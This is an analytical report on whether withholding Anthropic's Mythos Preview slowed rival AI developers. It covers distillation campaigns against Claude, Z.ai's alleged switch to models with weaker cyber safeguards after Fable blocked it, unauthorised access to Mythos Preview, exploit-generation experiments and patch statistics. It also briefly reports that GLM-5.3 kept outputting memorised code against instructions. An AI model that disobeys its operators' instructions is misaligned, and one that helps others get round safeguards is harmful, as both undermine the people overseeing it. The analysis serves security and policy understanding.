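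Irregular put vulnerabilities into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Reviewers found that memorised code played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that has been there from the start. The 80% figure overstates how much the model relied on memory, because in some of those runs memory only supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

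In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output memorised code, but the model repeatedly did. Pogorelec adds that Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too. Memorisation may therefore inflate all the models' scores for finding flaws without changing the lag much. It is less of a problem on the ranges, where the model has to break into a network it hasn't seen.

Developers tend to publicise the tests on which they do well. Axios reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a CyberGym score that beat that of Anthropic's Fable 5. But CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw, which makes it easier than finding a new flaw or building an exploit. *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian site noze, notes that CyberGym's creators got 759 crashes in one experiment, and that people confirmed only nine as zero-days. Epoch AI suspects that the leading models have more or less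 reached the highest possible score. Once that happens, a test can no longer show how far ahead the best model is, and the lag looks shorter than it is. ExploitBench now has the same problem, since GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

Luck can make the lag between closed and open models look longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result. If evaluators test more closed models than open ones, there are more chances for a closed model to have one.

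The evidence for the closest match between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview comes from Z.ai and Anthropic, which both benefit if people think GLM-5.3 is formidable. Z.ai wants GLM-5.3 to look close to the leading models, while Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that models like GLM-5.3 need stronger safeguards. Epoch AI and Irregular, which developed neither model, put GLM-5.3 further behind, which is a reason to give some weight to the longer estimates for August. The December comparison doesn't have this problem, because AISI ran both models itself and sells neither.

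## How rivals reach the capability

Z.ai and Moonshot AI took five to eight months to match models that Anthropic had withheld. Whether Anthropic's restraint slowed them depends on how they matched those models.

A rival can try several routes at once, and the fastest one sets the date. Suppose it would need *T*<sub>own</sub> months working alone, *T*<sub>copy</sub> months copying the leader's model and *T*<sub>theft</sub> months stealing it. It then has the capability after

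*T* = min(*T*<sub>own</sub>, *T*<sub>copy</sub>, *T*<sub>theft</sub>)

If rivals need three months to copy a released model or nine to develop the capability independently, and nobody steals the model, withholding it delays them by six months. If independent development takes four months, the delay is only one month. If a second leading developer sells a model that is nearly as good and just as easy to copy, withholding the first causes almost no delay. Attackers may also be able to do without a new model by using a weaker one with a better harness.

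### Independent training

OpenAI is the clearest case of a rival that reached the capability independently. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and developers need months to train and test a model of that size. OpenAI therefore can't have made it by copying Mythos Preview or in response to the announcement, and nothing Anthropic withheld could have prevented it. By June, Axios was reporting that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version for security work, beat even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

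Z.ai also says its progress is its own work. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv et al., 2026), the technical report on the model family, describes three rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The first round covers reasoning, the second covers long tasks with tools, and the third is general. Because each round can erase what the last one taught, the model also learns from its own earlier versions. Z.ai saved computing power by adopting DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a technique that concentrates computation on the most important parts of a text.

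AI agents built many of the practice tasks for GLM-5.3, so Z.ai needed a way to catch flawed tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

Hacking suits training by trial and error, because a computer can often check whether an attempt worked. ExploitGym, for instance, tests whether the model has read a secret string that it could reach only by taking control of the target program. A developer with enough such tasks doesn't need a stronger model to supply the answers, since its own model can learn from its successful attempts.

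Practice on this scale takes a lot of computing power, and Chinese developers have less of it. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74% and the Chinese share at 14%, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six months, a developer with 5.3 times less computing power would need to wait about 14 months, or 2.4 halvings, to reach that level.

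The actual lag in hacking is roughly half that or less. The halving time is only an assumption, and national shares don't show how much computing power one company can put into one model. Still, the calculation suggests that Chinese developers are making up for their shortage of chips, perhaps by improving their methods unusually quickly or by concentrating their chips on fewer models. Just Security also cites the Brookings Institution's suggestion that they rely partly on large-scale distillation.

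A shortage of chips is probably less of an obstacle to Chinese developers adding hacking skill to an existing model than to their training a new base model. KrASIA infers from GLM-5.3's progress that large gains may not always need another big pretraining run. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model, and he may be right about the next base model.

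### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model, the "teacher", and trains a weaker "student" to produce the same responses. If *x* is a prompt and *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>, … are the tokens of the teacher's response, training adjusts the student's parameters *θ* to make

−∑<sub>t</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>)

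as small as possible. Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's response, so a smaller sum means a closer imitation. The method needs only the teacher's text, which any customer can obtain. The most useful text is the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, because a bare answer gives the student little to imitate. Anthropic therefore shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and copiers look for ways to recover the original.

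The teacher can also write practice tasks and grade the student's attempts. The student then learns from its own successes as well as from the teacher's answers, so it can end up better than the teacher.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling another developer's model without permission is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

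The numbers grew over the following months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that a letter to US senators attributed nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba's Qwen lab. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the last column shows the daily average.

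| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic reports that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company that sold access to American models, probably to collect the customers' conversations.

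American agencies support the general accusation. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges shows that the companies wanted Claude's outputs, but it doesn't measure how much those outputs improved their models.

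Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, as its February report used the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned Global Times, quotes Tian Feng's view that the accusations are an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later added to its list of accused companies. Tian is right that distillation is common in the industry, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fake accounts.

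### Did Z.ai copy its hacking skill?

The most important allegation concerns GLM-5.3, because it was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview in exploit development. According to Anthropic, before the model's release, Z.ai's researchers used public collections of vulnerabilities to make capture-the-flag puzzles. They had the best model from another, unnamed American developer solve the puzzles, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

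Z.ai had first tried to use Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale. Anthropic says Fable's cyber safeguards foiled the attempt, and that Z.ai's employees then switched to the other two models "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Anthropic presumably knows about the other developer's model because Opus 4.6 had to read its answers to grade them.

If this is accurate, GLM-5.3's rapid progress in exploitation is easier to explain than Z.ai suggested. Opus 4.6 rarely managed to write an exploit, so it could hardly have taught GLM-5.3 to do so, but the other model may have been much better at it. Outsiders can't easily check, because Z.ai hasn't disclosed GLM-5.3's training data. The allegation is also compatible with Z.ai's account. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 on another model's solutions, trained it further by reinforcement learning, and truthfully called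 all of that post-training.

If the allegation is true, Fable's safeguards apparently kept Z.ai from copying Fable's hacking skill, but Z.ai needed only one sufficiently capable model with weaker safeguards, and another company was selling one. In terms of the formula above, Anthropic lengthened *T*<sub>copy</sub> for its own model, but Z.ai could still copy the capability faster from another developer's model.

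Copying a lot of general reasoning doesn't seem to be enough. Anthropic's researchers found that a distilled model can gain dangerous cyber skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about the subject. But Alibaba collected far more exchanges than Z.ai, and *GLM-5.3* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both scored lower than GLM-5.3 on both exploitation tests. General copying may supply part of the foundation, but Z.ai's security-specific work probably explains most of the difference. Some of Moonshot's exchanges may also have come too late for Kimi K3, which appeared in mid-July. They could have helped with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, after Anthropic's report.

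Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the article doesn't describe Graphistry's evidence. Anthropic later reported that Z.ai had extracted reasoning from Opus 4.8 over ten days in June. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month, so it more likely used the extracted reasoning for GLM-5.3.

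### Can a copy beat the original?

In April, a White House memorandum argued that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". If that were always true, withholding the best model would permanently stop copiers from matching it.

*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) presents evidence against this. Its ten test scenarios were built from vulnerabilities that Lebovic's team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Each model had to find and exploit the flaws on its own. The flaws weren't public, so developers couldn't have trained their models on the answers. Two models allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, did better than Opus 4.6. A much smaller Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, also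 beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

These models may not have been mainly copies, or their developers may have started from Claude's outputs and then improved the models with their own training. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the teacher model's ability didn't limit the student's. Ten scenarios are a small sample, though, and Lebovic notes that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM-5.1. Surpassing Opus 4.6 was also far from matching Mythos Preview.

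Withholding Mythos Preview kept its outputs away from rivals who might have trained on them. Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen no attempts to distil either Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. This protection was nearly complete until June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5 is essentially Mythos 5 with cyber safeguards, so rivals could then train on much of the same general reasoning, even if the safeguards blocked requests for exploits.

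### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

A rival or an attacker might instead try to gain access to the withheld model. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web, the members met in a private Discord channel about unreleased AI models and apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. Fortune (2026) adds that one member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in. The two accounts are consistent if the contractor's access let the group into the right system and the guess located the model within it.

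The evidence that the group got in is fairly strong, because its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. How they used the model is less certain. Bloomberg's source said they used it regularly but not for cyber security (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, and saw no sign that its own systems were affected. In September it wrote that it had found no malicious activity on any Mythos model.

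The group reportedly had access to a model running on a service, so Anthropic could cut off that access, which it couldn't do if someone had stolen the weights. The group could in principle have collected outputs for distillation, but even the smallest campaign Anthropic described in February took over 150,000 exchanges, and a handful of people making that many requests would probably attract attention.

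Hobbyists were using the model on the same day that Anthropic called it too dangerous for general release. They still had access two weeks later, when they demonstrated it to Bloomberg. A criminal or a spy would have had good reason to keep such access secret. Stolen credentials are another risk, since each Glasswing member needs some way to log in. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole an AI access key from a victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

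Withholding a model leaves fewer logins to steal but makes each stolen one more valuable. No public evidence suggests that Z.ai or Moonshot caught up through theft.

### Better harnesses around weaker models

If a good harness could make an ordinary model as useful to an attacker as Mythos Preview, withholding Mythos Preview would have achieved little from the start. The security startup AISLE has made the best-known claims of this kind. According to Epoch AI, AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In June, Axios reported that AISLE also claimed its own system of AI agents was beating Mythos in several tests. AISLE sells AI security tools, so it benefits if customers believe these claims.

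Recognising a known flaw is much easier than finding it. *Will It Mythos?*, the test of nine bugs that Mythos had found, gives a rough idea of the difference. Before the test, swelljoe confirmed that several models could identify every bug when told where it was and what to look for. When the models were told only which file to examine, the best of those that finished all nine cases found four. Some bugs were especially hard because they involved several files, so finding them required working out how one part of the program used another.

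Naming the right file also removes much of the work. swelljoe defends this by noting that auditors usually go through a project file by file, but auditors also have to examine all the other files, and each of them can produce a false alarm. Suppose a project has 10,000 files, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches 44% of the flaws, about the rate in swelljoe's test, would find four or five. If it also raised a false alarm on 1% of the clean files, there would be about 100 false alarms, and somebody would have to check all the reports to find the roughly 4% that were real.

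swelljoe reports that Gemma 4 and GPT-5.5 raised no false alarms, but every file in the test contained a real bug. The test therefore shows little about how either model would do on thousands of clean files. swelljoe also gave most models only one run per bug and warns that the results prove nothing.

The same test provides some evidence against the idea that better harnesses improve results. swelljoe first ran the models in full-featured coding agents as well as in a basic harness. No model did better in an agent, a couple did worse, and the cost was consistently higher. But these agents were general-purpose, and a harness designed for security work might help more.

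Harnesses are also easy to get, so they can't explain why the leaders are ahead. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3's hacking tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Attackers can download frameworks that automate much of an attack, as Anthropic notes in its September report. A harness can let a model work for longer and try more approaches. The scores on ExploitGym show how much extra time alone can achieve.

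| Model | Tasks completed in two hours | Tasks completed in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 |
| Mythos 5 | 181 | 247 |

On this test, extra time helped, but not enough for a weaker model to match a stronger one. Kimi K3 nearly doubled its score when given three times as long to work. But GLM-5.2 completed far fewer tasks in six hours than GLM-5.3 did in two, and GLM-5.3 in six hours still fell well short of Mythos 5 in two.

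### Finding flaws and exploiting them

AISLE's first claim and swelljoe's test also don't cover exploitation, where Mythos Preview made its larger advance. Epoch AI notes that the model could often turn a flaw into control of a program even with very little information about it. The model broke every contract in a test based on 405 Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025.

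Its lead in finding flaws was harder to measure because, as of June, there was no good benchmark for it. The curl project, where Mythos Preview found so little, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than those tools had.

The two skills also help each other, because a model that can write a working exploit can use it to prove that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raises relatively few false alarms. In the example of the 10,000 files, a model that could test its own reports would spare people most of the work of checking the 100 false ones. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore probably also denied attackers some practical help in finding flaws, even if weaker models could recognise most of the same ones.

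In April, a patient attacker with a good harness could already search for flaws, and Anthropic's decision did little to change that. But no public evidence shows a harness bringing an older model up to Mythos Preview's level at writing exploits.

### Did the announcement help rivals?

Anthropic withheld the model but disclosed a great deal about it. Knowing that the capability was achievable made it less risky for rivals to invest in it. They could also learn that Anthropic had used a simple harness and had not trained the model specifically for hacking.

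Anthropic's public list of the flaws that Mythos had found was also useful. swelljoe built a benchmark from it using the version of each program from just before the fix, and a rival could make training tasks the same way. But the list probably added little, because developers already had CyberGym, with 1,507 past vulnerabilities, ExploitGym, with 898, and the public collections that Z.ai allegedly used.

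Some Chinese companies publicly measured their work against Anthropic's models. In June, the security company 360 Technology said it had developed its own version of Mythos. Axios reported that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, predicted an open-source model would rival Fable before the end of the year. These statements show that Anthropic's models had become a target to match, but companies often compare themselves with the leader regardless of what they had planned to build. Fable was also already on sale when Tang made his prediction, so its release may have influenced him more than the April announcement did.

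Rivals took about as long to match Mythos Preview as they had taken to match earlier models, so the announcement probably didn't speed them up much. An advance this large would normally take longer to match, and the announcement may have offset that extra time, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Anthropic could have said less about the model, but it could hardly have kept it secret while about fifty organisations were using it. A vaguer announcement would also have given everyone outside the programme less reason to prepare. The most useful details for a rival would have been the training methods and the model's outputs. Anthropic did not publish the methods, and it published only a few examples of the outputs.

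## What defenders did with the head start

Defenders had Mythos Preview almost to themselves from 7 April until late August, when Z.ai published the weights of a model that wrote exploits about as well. In those months they found far more flaws than they could fix. To close a flaw, someone has to find it, confirm it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write a fix, and users have to install it.

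### What Glasswing's members found

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its roughly fifty partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

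The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity, and this figure is the one comparable to May's 10,000, which left out minor flaws.

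The new total comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because partners with more to report were probably more likely to answer.

Both totals count discoveries, not repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the programme, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without telling anyone. Some indirect signs suggest the partners fixed a lot. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its monthly batches of fixes to keep growing for some time.

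### Thousands of reports, hundreds of fixes

The records are better for open-source projects, where Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found. The November figures below come from the dashboard, and the May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
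| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce each candidate and judge its severity, and says this human review is the bottleneck. By November the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates and judged 94% of those to be real. Only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers after outside review. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

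Maintainers had fixed 12% of the 5,087 flaws they knew about, up from 6% in May. That is the lowest completion rate of any stage measured, slightly below the rate for review. It is also harder to raise. Anthropic can hire more reviewers or skip the review, but someone who knows the code still has to deal with each report. The 12% slightly understates maintainers' performance, because they had received some of the reports only days earlier.

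In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious bug takes two weeks on average to fix, but that average presumably covers only fixed bugs. On 22 May, maintainers had 1,499 unfixed reports, and over the next five months they fixed 532 flaws. Even if all 532 were among those reports, more than 900 of the reports would still have been open in November, apart from any that Anthropic had withdrawn or merged with others.

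Critics noticed early how few vulnerabilities had been fixed. In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that "almost none of them has been patched", suspected something fishy in the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, was harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It examined Anthropic's ledger of individual findings and counted 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings.

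The ledger's figure of 217 is almost certainly too low. VulnCheck's own list has 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and the dashboard shows 629 fixes. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until the deadline for fixing it has passed. But even 629 is small compared with 37,966.

Anthropic's ledger provides very little evidence of how often outsiders rediscover the flaws Anthropic finds. Such evidence would be valuable for estimating how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. VulnCheck takes the more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Flaws that somebody else had already reported are among the 419 withdrawn entries, mixed with retractions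 and clerical changes.

### What maintainers say

Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design fixes. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports from other people.

In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a faster way to get vulnerability reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans the projects that sign up and sends them the model's findings without human review. The service's guide, *OSS Scanner*, acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service to those that can keep up with serious reports. The service removes Anthropic's review bottleneck by leaving maintainers to check the findings.

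The curl project signed up, and on 5 November it received a single email containing 45 vulnerability reports and 23 ordinary bugs. According to Stenberg (2026) in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. After almost two weeks of work, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing.

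Stenberg thinks the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". They were also too long and described problems that no user had run into. A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Stenberg is glad to know about the bugs, but may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

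Curl's early verdicts are close to Anthropic's 94% accuracy rate, although VulnCheck cites them as a reason to doubt it. The rate includes real bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing, and by that generous standard 41 of the 45 curl reports were accurate. Only 11% of the reports described something that curl's maintainers would call a vulnerability. Other projects may well get more serious findings, because few have been audited as much as curl, and curl had just raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Still, maintainers have to read every report to find the few serious ones.

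Anthropic has helped these projects mostly by giving them more access to AI. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a new fund with $35 million in credits for using Claude, far more than the $4 million the company had donated. Credits can pay for a model to sort reports and draft patches, but they can't pay a volunteer to check the drafts. Somebody should check them, because AI-written patches can introduce new security problems, according to work by 1Password and Veracode cited by The Hacker News.

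### Companies that fix their own code

Repairs went much faster where the people who found the flaws also owned the code. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's paid staff knew the browser, and Mozilla controlled the release.

In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, businesses used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers had by then fixed 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses repairing their own code, without having to wait for outside volunteers. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity, but the comparison suggests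 that defenders' progress depended at least as much on who had to make the repair as on which model found the flaw. Opus 4.7 was also on general sale, so withholding Mythos Preview contributed little to the businesses' fixes.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, which gives defenders early access to its leading models so they can find and patch vulnerabilities. Anthropic's totals leave out whatever Daybreak's members found and fixed, so they understate what defenders as a whole did with the head start.

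### Turning fixes into attacks

Attackers can use a published fix to develop an exploit before users update, but this used to be slow, specialised work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much language models speed this up. They gave several Claude models 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, with safeguards off and no internet access. To show it had found the right flaw, each model first had to crash the old version of the engine but not the repaired one. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 fixes, the first in about 12 minutes. It then turned eight of the crashes into working exploits in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, the best of the public models, produced two.

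Windows was a harder test because the models had no source code to read. They got 21 Windows kernel fixes in the form any customer receives. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the unpatched system, and for eight it built a full exploit chain that gave an ordinary user account complete control of the machine. The chains cost about $2,000 each, and no other model completed one.

These attacks were faster than the updates. For the Firefox flaws, Mozilla took a median of 19 days to ship a fix to users after publishing it in its source code. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in under an hour. On Windows, Microsoft's automatic service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a customer's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11.

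Each experiment covered only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the engine outside the full browser, and the Windows chains need an attacker who already has an account on the machine. Even so, the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 is some of the best evidence that withholding the stronger model helped. In June, an attacker who got past the safeguards of the best public Claude model could have turned a few of these fixes into exploits, compared with about 40% of them using Mythos Preview. Software makers could therefore publish fixes at less risk while attackers lacked access to the model.

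By October that was no longer true of Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and up to 48 hours to attack the current release. The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing.

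By then Mozilla had moved from monthly to weekly updates, but that was still too slow. The six successes were not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all used the same second, unpublished flaw to get around the browser's protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, so the next attacker will need a replacement. Mozilla's earlier search with Mythos Preview had either missed the flaw or taken place before it existed. The $1,000 also excludes the cost of building the test environment and running early trials, which brought the total for Firefox to over $100,000. A criminal group would also have to do some of that work, but only once.

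GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed. But the failure shows that a browser's design and defences can make a large difference even when attackers can see the fixes.

Real attackers can be faster still. Anthropic's scans with Mythos had found a flaw that let attackers forge a login session in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a program for sharing files over the web. Attackers were targeting it the day after its disclosure. By VulnCheck's count in November, it was one of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had exploited. The other let attackers insert their own database commands into Ghost, a publishing system.

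Neither flaw required the long exploit chains that Mythos Preview is unusually good at building. Forging a session or inserting a database command is often simple once someone knows where the weakness is, so attackers may have managed without AI. For flaws like these, keeping a strong exploit-writing model from attackers gives users very little extra time to update.

### Why a burst of fixes can help attackers

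Glasswing was meant to produce many fixes at once, which gives attackers more to choose from. Suppose that an attacker's model can turn each fix into an exploit with probability *e*, independently of the others. If a release contains *k* fixes, the chance that at least one of them yields an exploit is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>

In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, *e* was about 40% for Mythos Preview and 11% for Opus 4.8 on Firefox.

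| Fixes in the release | *e* = 40% | *e* = 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% | 44% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 90% |

The stronger model is nearly four times as likely as the weaker one to succeed when each has one fix to study, but with twenty fixes the weaker model is almost as likely to succeed. Large batches of fixes therefore remove some of the protection of withholding the best model. Real fixes vary in difficulty, so the true chances of success probably rise more slowly than this as the number of fixes grows.

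The benefit and the harm also go to different people. In a hypothetical program with 100 flaws, attackers would have found and exploited five on their own. Defenders find and fix all 100, then attackers study the fixes and exploit 40% of the other 95. Users who update at once have no flaws left for attackers to exploit, while those who haven't updated have 43 instead of five.

The extra 38 matter more for some machines than for others. An attacker needs only one way in, so a computer that nobody has updated for years was already easy to break into and loses little security. A machine that runs a few weeks or months behind on updates loses the most, because before the burst an attacker might have needed a zero-day to get into it. Many organisations can't simply decide to update faster. As Xiao and colleagues note, industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance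 periods or depend on a supplier for updates.

Leaving the flaws unfixed would not protect these users for long either, because attackers with a model like GLM-5.3 can search for flaws themselves. A burst of fixes harms these users least while attackers are still poor at exploiting it, as they were between April and August.

### How many flaws remained

In the earlier model of a head start, defenders fix 10% or 20% of the remaining flaws each month. The dashboard's counts give a real rate for one group of flaws, those that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers fixed about 99 a month. Unfixed reports rose from 1,499 to 4,458, an average of about 3,000 if the rise was steady. The monthly rate *r* was therefore about 3.3%.

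At that rate, a five-month lead leaves 85% of the flaws unfixed, compared with 59% at the slower of the two invented rates. If developers also add new flaws equal to 2% of the original stock each month, 94% remain. Doubling the lead to ten months would reduce the unfixed share only from 85% to about 71%, while fixing flaws three times as fast would reduce it further in five months. For open-source projects, a few more people to fix bugs would probably have helped more than a few more months of Anthropic's restraint.

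The 3.3% figure overstates progress because it covers only the flaws that reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed less than 2% of all the candidates on Anthropic's list by November. But Anthropic tells its reviewers to prioritize high- and critical-severity flaws, and reviewers and maintainers probably dealt with the worst ones first, so the fixes may have removed more than 2% of the danger.

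Nobody can do the same calculation for the software that Glasswing's partners own, and that gap matters more than any uncertainty in the open-source figures. If the partners fixed just 10% of the 129,000 vulnerabilities they verified, that is 12,900 fixes, about twenty times as many as the open-source maintainers made. If they fixed most of them, as Mozilla's example suggests they could, the head start did a great deal to secure some of the world's most widely used software.

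The total number of flaws is also unknown, so no one can say what share even 129,000 represents. Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainers release the repair, but doesn't know how many users have installed it. The records also don't show which of the repaired flaws attackers would have found.

It is just as hard to say how many of these flaws defenders would have found without Mythos Preview. Stenberg expected that somebody else with a capable model would have reported the same problems if curl had never asked Anthropic for a scan.

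## Whether wider access has led to more harm

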